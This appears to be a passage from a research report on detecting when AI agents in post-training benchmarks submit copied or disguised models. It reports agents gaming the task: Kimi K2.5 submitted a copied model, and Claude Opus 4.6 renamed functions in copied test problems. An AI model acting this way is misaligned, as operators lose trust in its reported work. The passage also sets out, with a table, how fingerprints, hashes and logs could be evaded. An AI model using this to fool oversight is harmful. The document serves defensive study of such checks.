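More diffuse marks may last longer. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) trains a model to organise its conclusions in a recognisable way when it answers questions on a chosen subject. The method detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and condition tested and never in an unmarked model. The mark also passed to a student model through distillation when only 5% of the training data came from that subject.

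### Matches that someone has forged

A method can also make the opposite error and match a model to a source it didn't come from. Zhang and colleagues produced such a false match with HuRef, the method that found 94% of related pairs on LeafBench. HuRef calculates quantities that survive reordering, but the result depends on which input tokens the tester chooses. By searching for suitable tokens, Zhang and colleagues raised the similarity between Llama-2-7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

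This attack would help someone make a false accusation, but an operator can guard against it by fixing the inputs in advance. *FIT-Print* (2025) builds protection against false claims into the fingerprint by requiring the model to produce a predetermined target. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would make false claims harder but still possible.

Forging a match by changing the weights was much harder in the one test conducted. Llama-2-7B was trained to imitate the SELF fingerprint of Qwen2.5-7B, but the distance between the two fell only from 57.4 to 52.7, and a match required less than 24. The altered model was still only about 6.1 from the original Llama, and its perplexity reached 4,071 on one test. An agent that used this method to pass off an unrelated model as a descendant of its assigned base model would ruin the model and still fail the fingerprint test.

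A secret pattern in the base model's weights may be easier to forge, because the unmarked base model is public. An agent with both versions could work out what the operator changed. The operator can make this harder by serving only the marked copy, but it should not treat the pattern as proof that the agent started from that copy.

An exact match can mislead an operator without any forgery. If an honest agent uploads a backup of its model, or a stranger publishes a copy after the run, a later search will find a public model identical to the submission. The operator then needs dated checkpoints to show which model came first.

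### What hiding costs an agent

The ten-hour limit does little to discourage an agent from disguising a copied model. Reordering weights requires no training. The attack on TrFP took 1,000 training steps. If each step used 10,000 tokens, training a 1.7-billion-weight model would take about four minutes on one H100 at the processor speed reported for OPEN-1B, plus the time needed to keep measuring the fingerprint. An agent could spend most of its ten hours on honest attempts, as Kimi K2.5 did, and still have time to disguise a copy.

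Lost quality matters more, but an agent can tolerate a large loss. In PostTrainBench, a disguised official model could lose 45% of its average score and still equal the best agent's honest result. To equal Claude Opus 4.6's honest scores, it could lose 89% of its score on creative writing but only 11% on function calling.

The damage in the SELF attacks would probably exceed those margins, since a model with a perplexity in the thousands can hardly write a sentence. The published results for TrFP are not precise enough to tell whether its damage would too.

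The agent also has to prepare for tests that it can't see, and an operator can add another test with little computing time. In LeafBench's timing trial, three methods that inspect a model's internals each took 50 seconds or less to process four models on two consumer graphics cards. TRAP, which searches for special prompts, took about three hours. Disguising the model also adds entries to the operator's log of which programs read and wrote model files.

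The table shows how each kind of evidence could fail and what might still reveal the swap. "Measured" means researchers tested the point on at least one model, and "inferred" means it follows from how the method works.

| Evidence | What defeats it | What that costs the agent | What would still show the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Any change to the file (inferred) | Almost nothing (inferred) | Comparing the weights (measured) |
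| Direct comparison of weights | Reordering them (measured) | No noticeable quality (measured) | The changed order, which honest training would not produce (inferred) |
| Fingerprints of common ancestry | Training against known test texts (measured for TrFP) | Some quality, and more under a stronger attack (measured) | Secret test texts (measured), or a poor match with the assigned base (inferred) |
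| Share of the official update in the submission | Distillation, or copying a model that is not on the operator's list (inferred) | Real training, or finding a suitable model (inferred) | Download records, and a missing training job if the agent copied a model (inferred) |
| Answers from a running service | Interfering with the service (measured) | Little quality (measured) | The weights, if the operator can obtain them (inferred) |
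| A mark trained into the base model's behaviour | Further training or pruning (measured) | Training time, or some quality after pruning (measured) | Download records and comparison of weights (inferred) |
| A secret pattern in the base model's weights | Finding the pattern by comparison with the public model (inferred) | Little, if the agent has both copies (inferred) | Download records and a replay of the training (inferred) |
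| Training record | A forged record, if the checks are weak (measured) | Less computation than training (measured) | Replaying every segment from the assigned base model (inferred) |
| Run log | Tampering, or an event that the operator does not record (inferred) | Depends on the agent's access to the log (inferred) | Comparing the weights and rerunning the script (inferred) |

An agent needs the least disguise when it copies someone else's private fine-tune of the permitted base model. It has no reason to alter the weights, so the model loses no quality.

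### Agents have not been the attackers

No AI agent in these studies tried to disguise a substituted model. Human researchers designed the attacks, and several of them were testing their own detection methods. Kimi K2.5 submitted its copied model unchanged. In the closest case, which involved training data rather than a model, Claude Opus 4.6 renamed functions in copied test problems.

An operator could measure the risk by asking an agent, in a closed environment, to disguise the official instruct model so that it passes the tests. The operator would record how often the tests caught the swap and how much of the official score the disguised model kept. It should tell the agent about some of the tests and keep others secret, since TrFP gave opposite verdicts on the same models depending on which texts the attacker had seen. It should also repeat the exercise with each new generation of agents,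 because newer agents may manage disguises that earlier ones couldn't.
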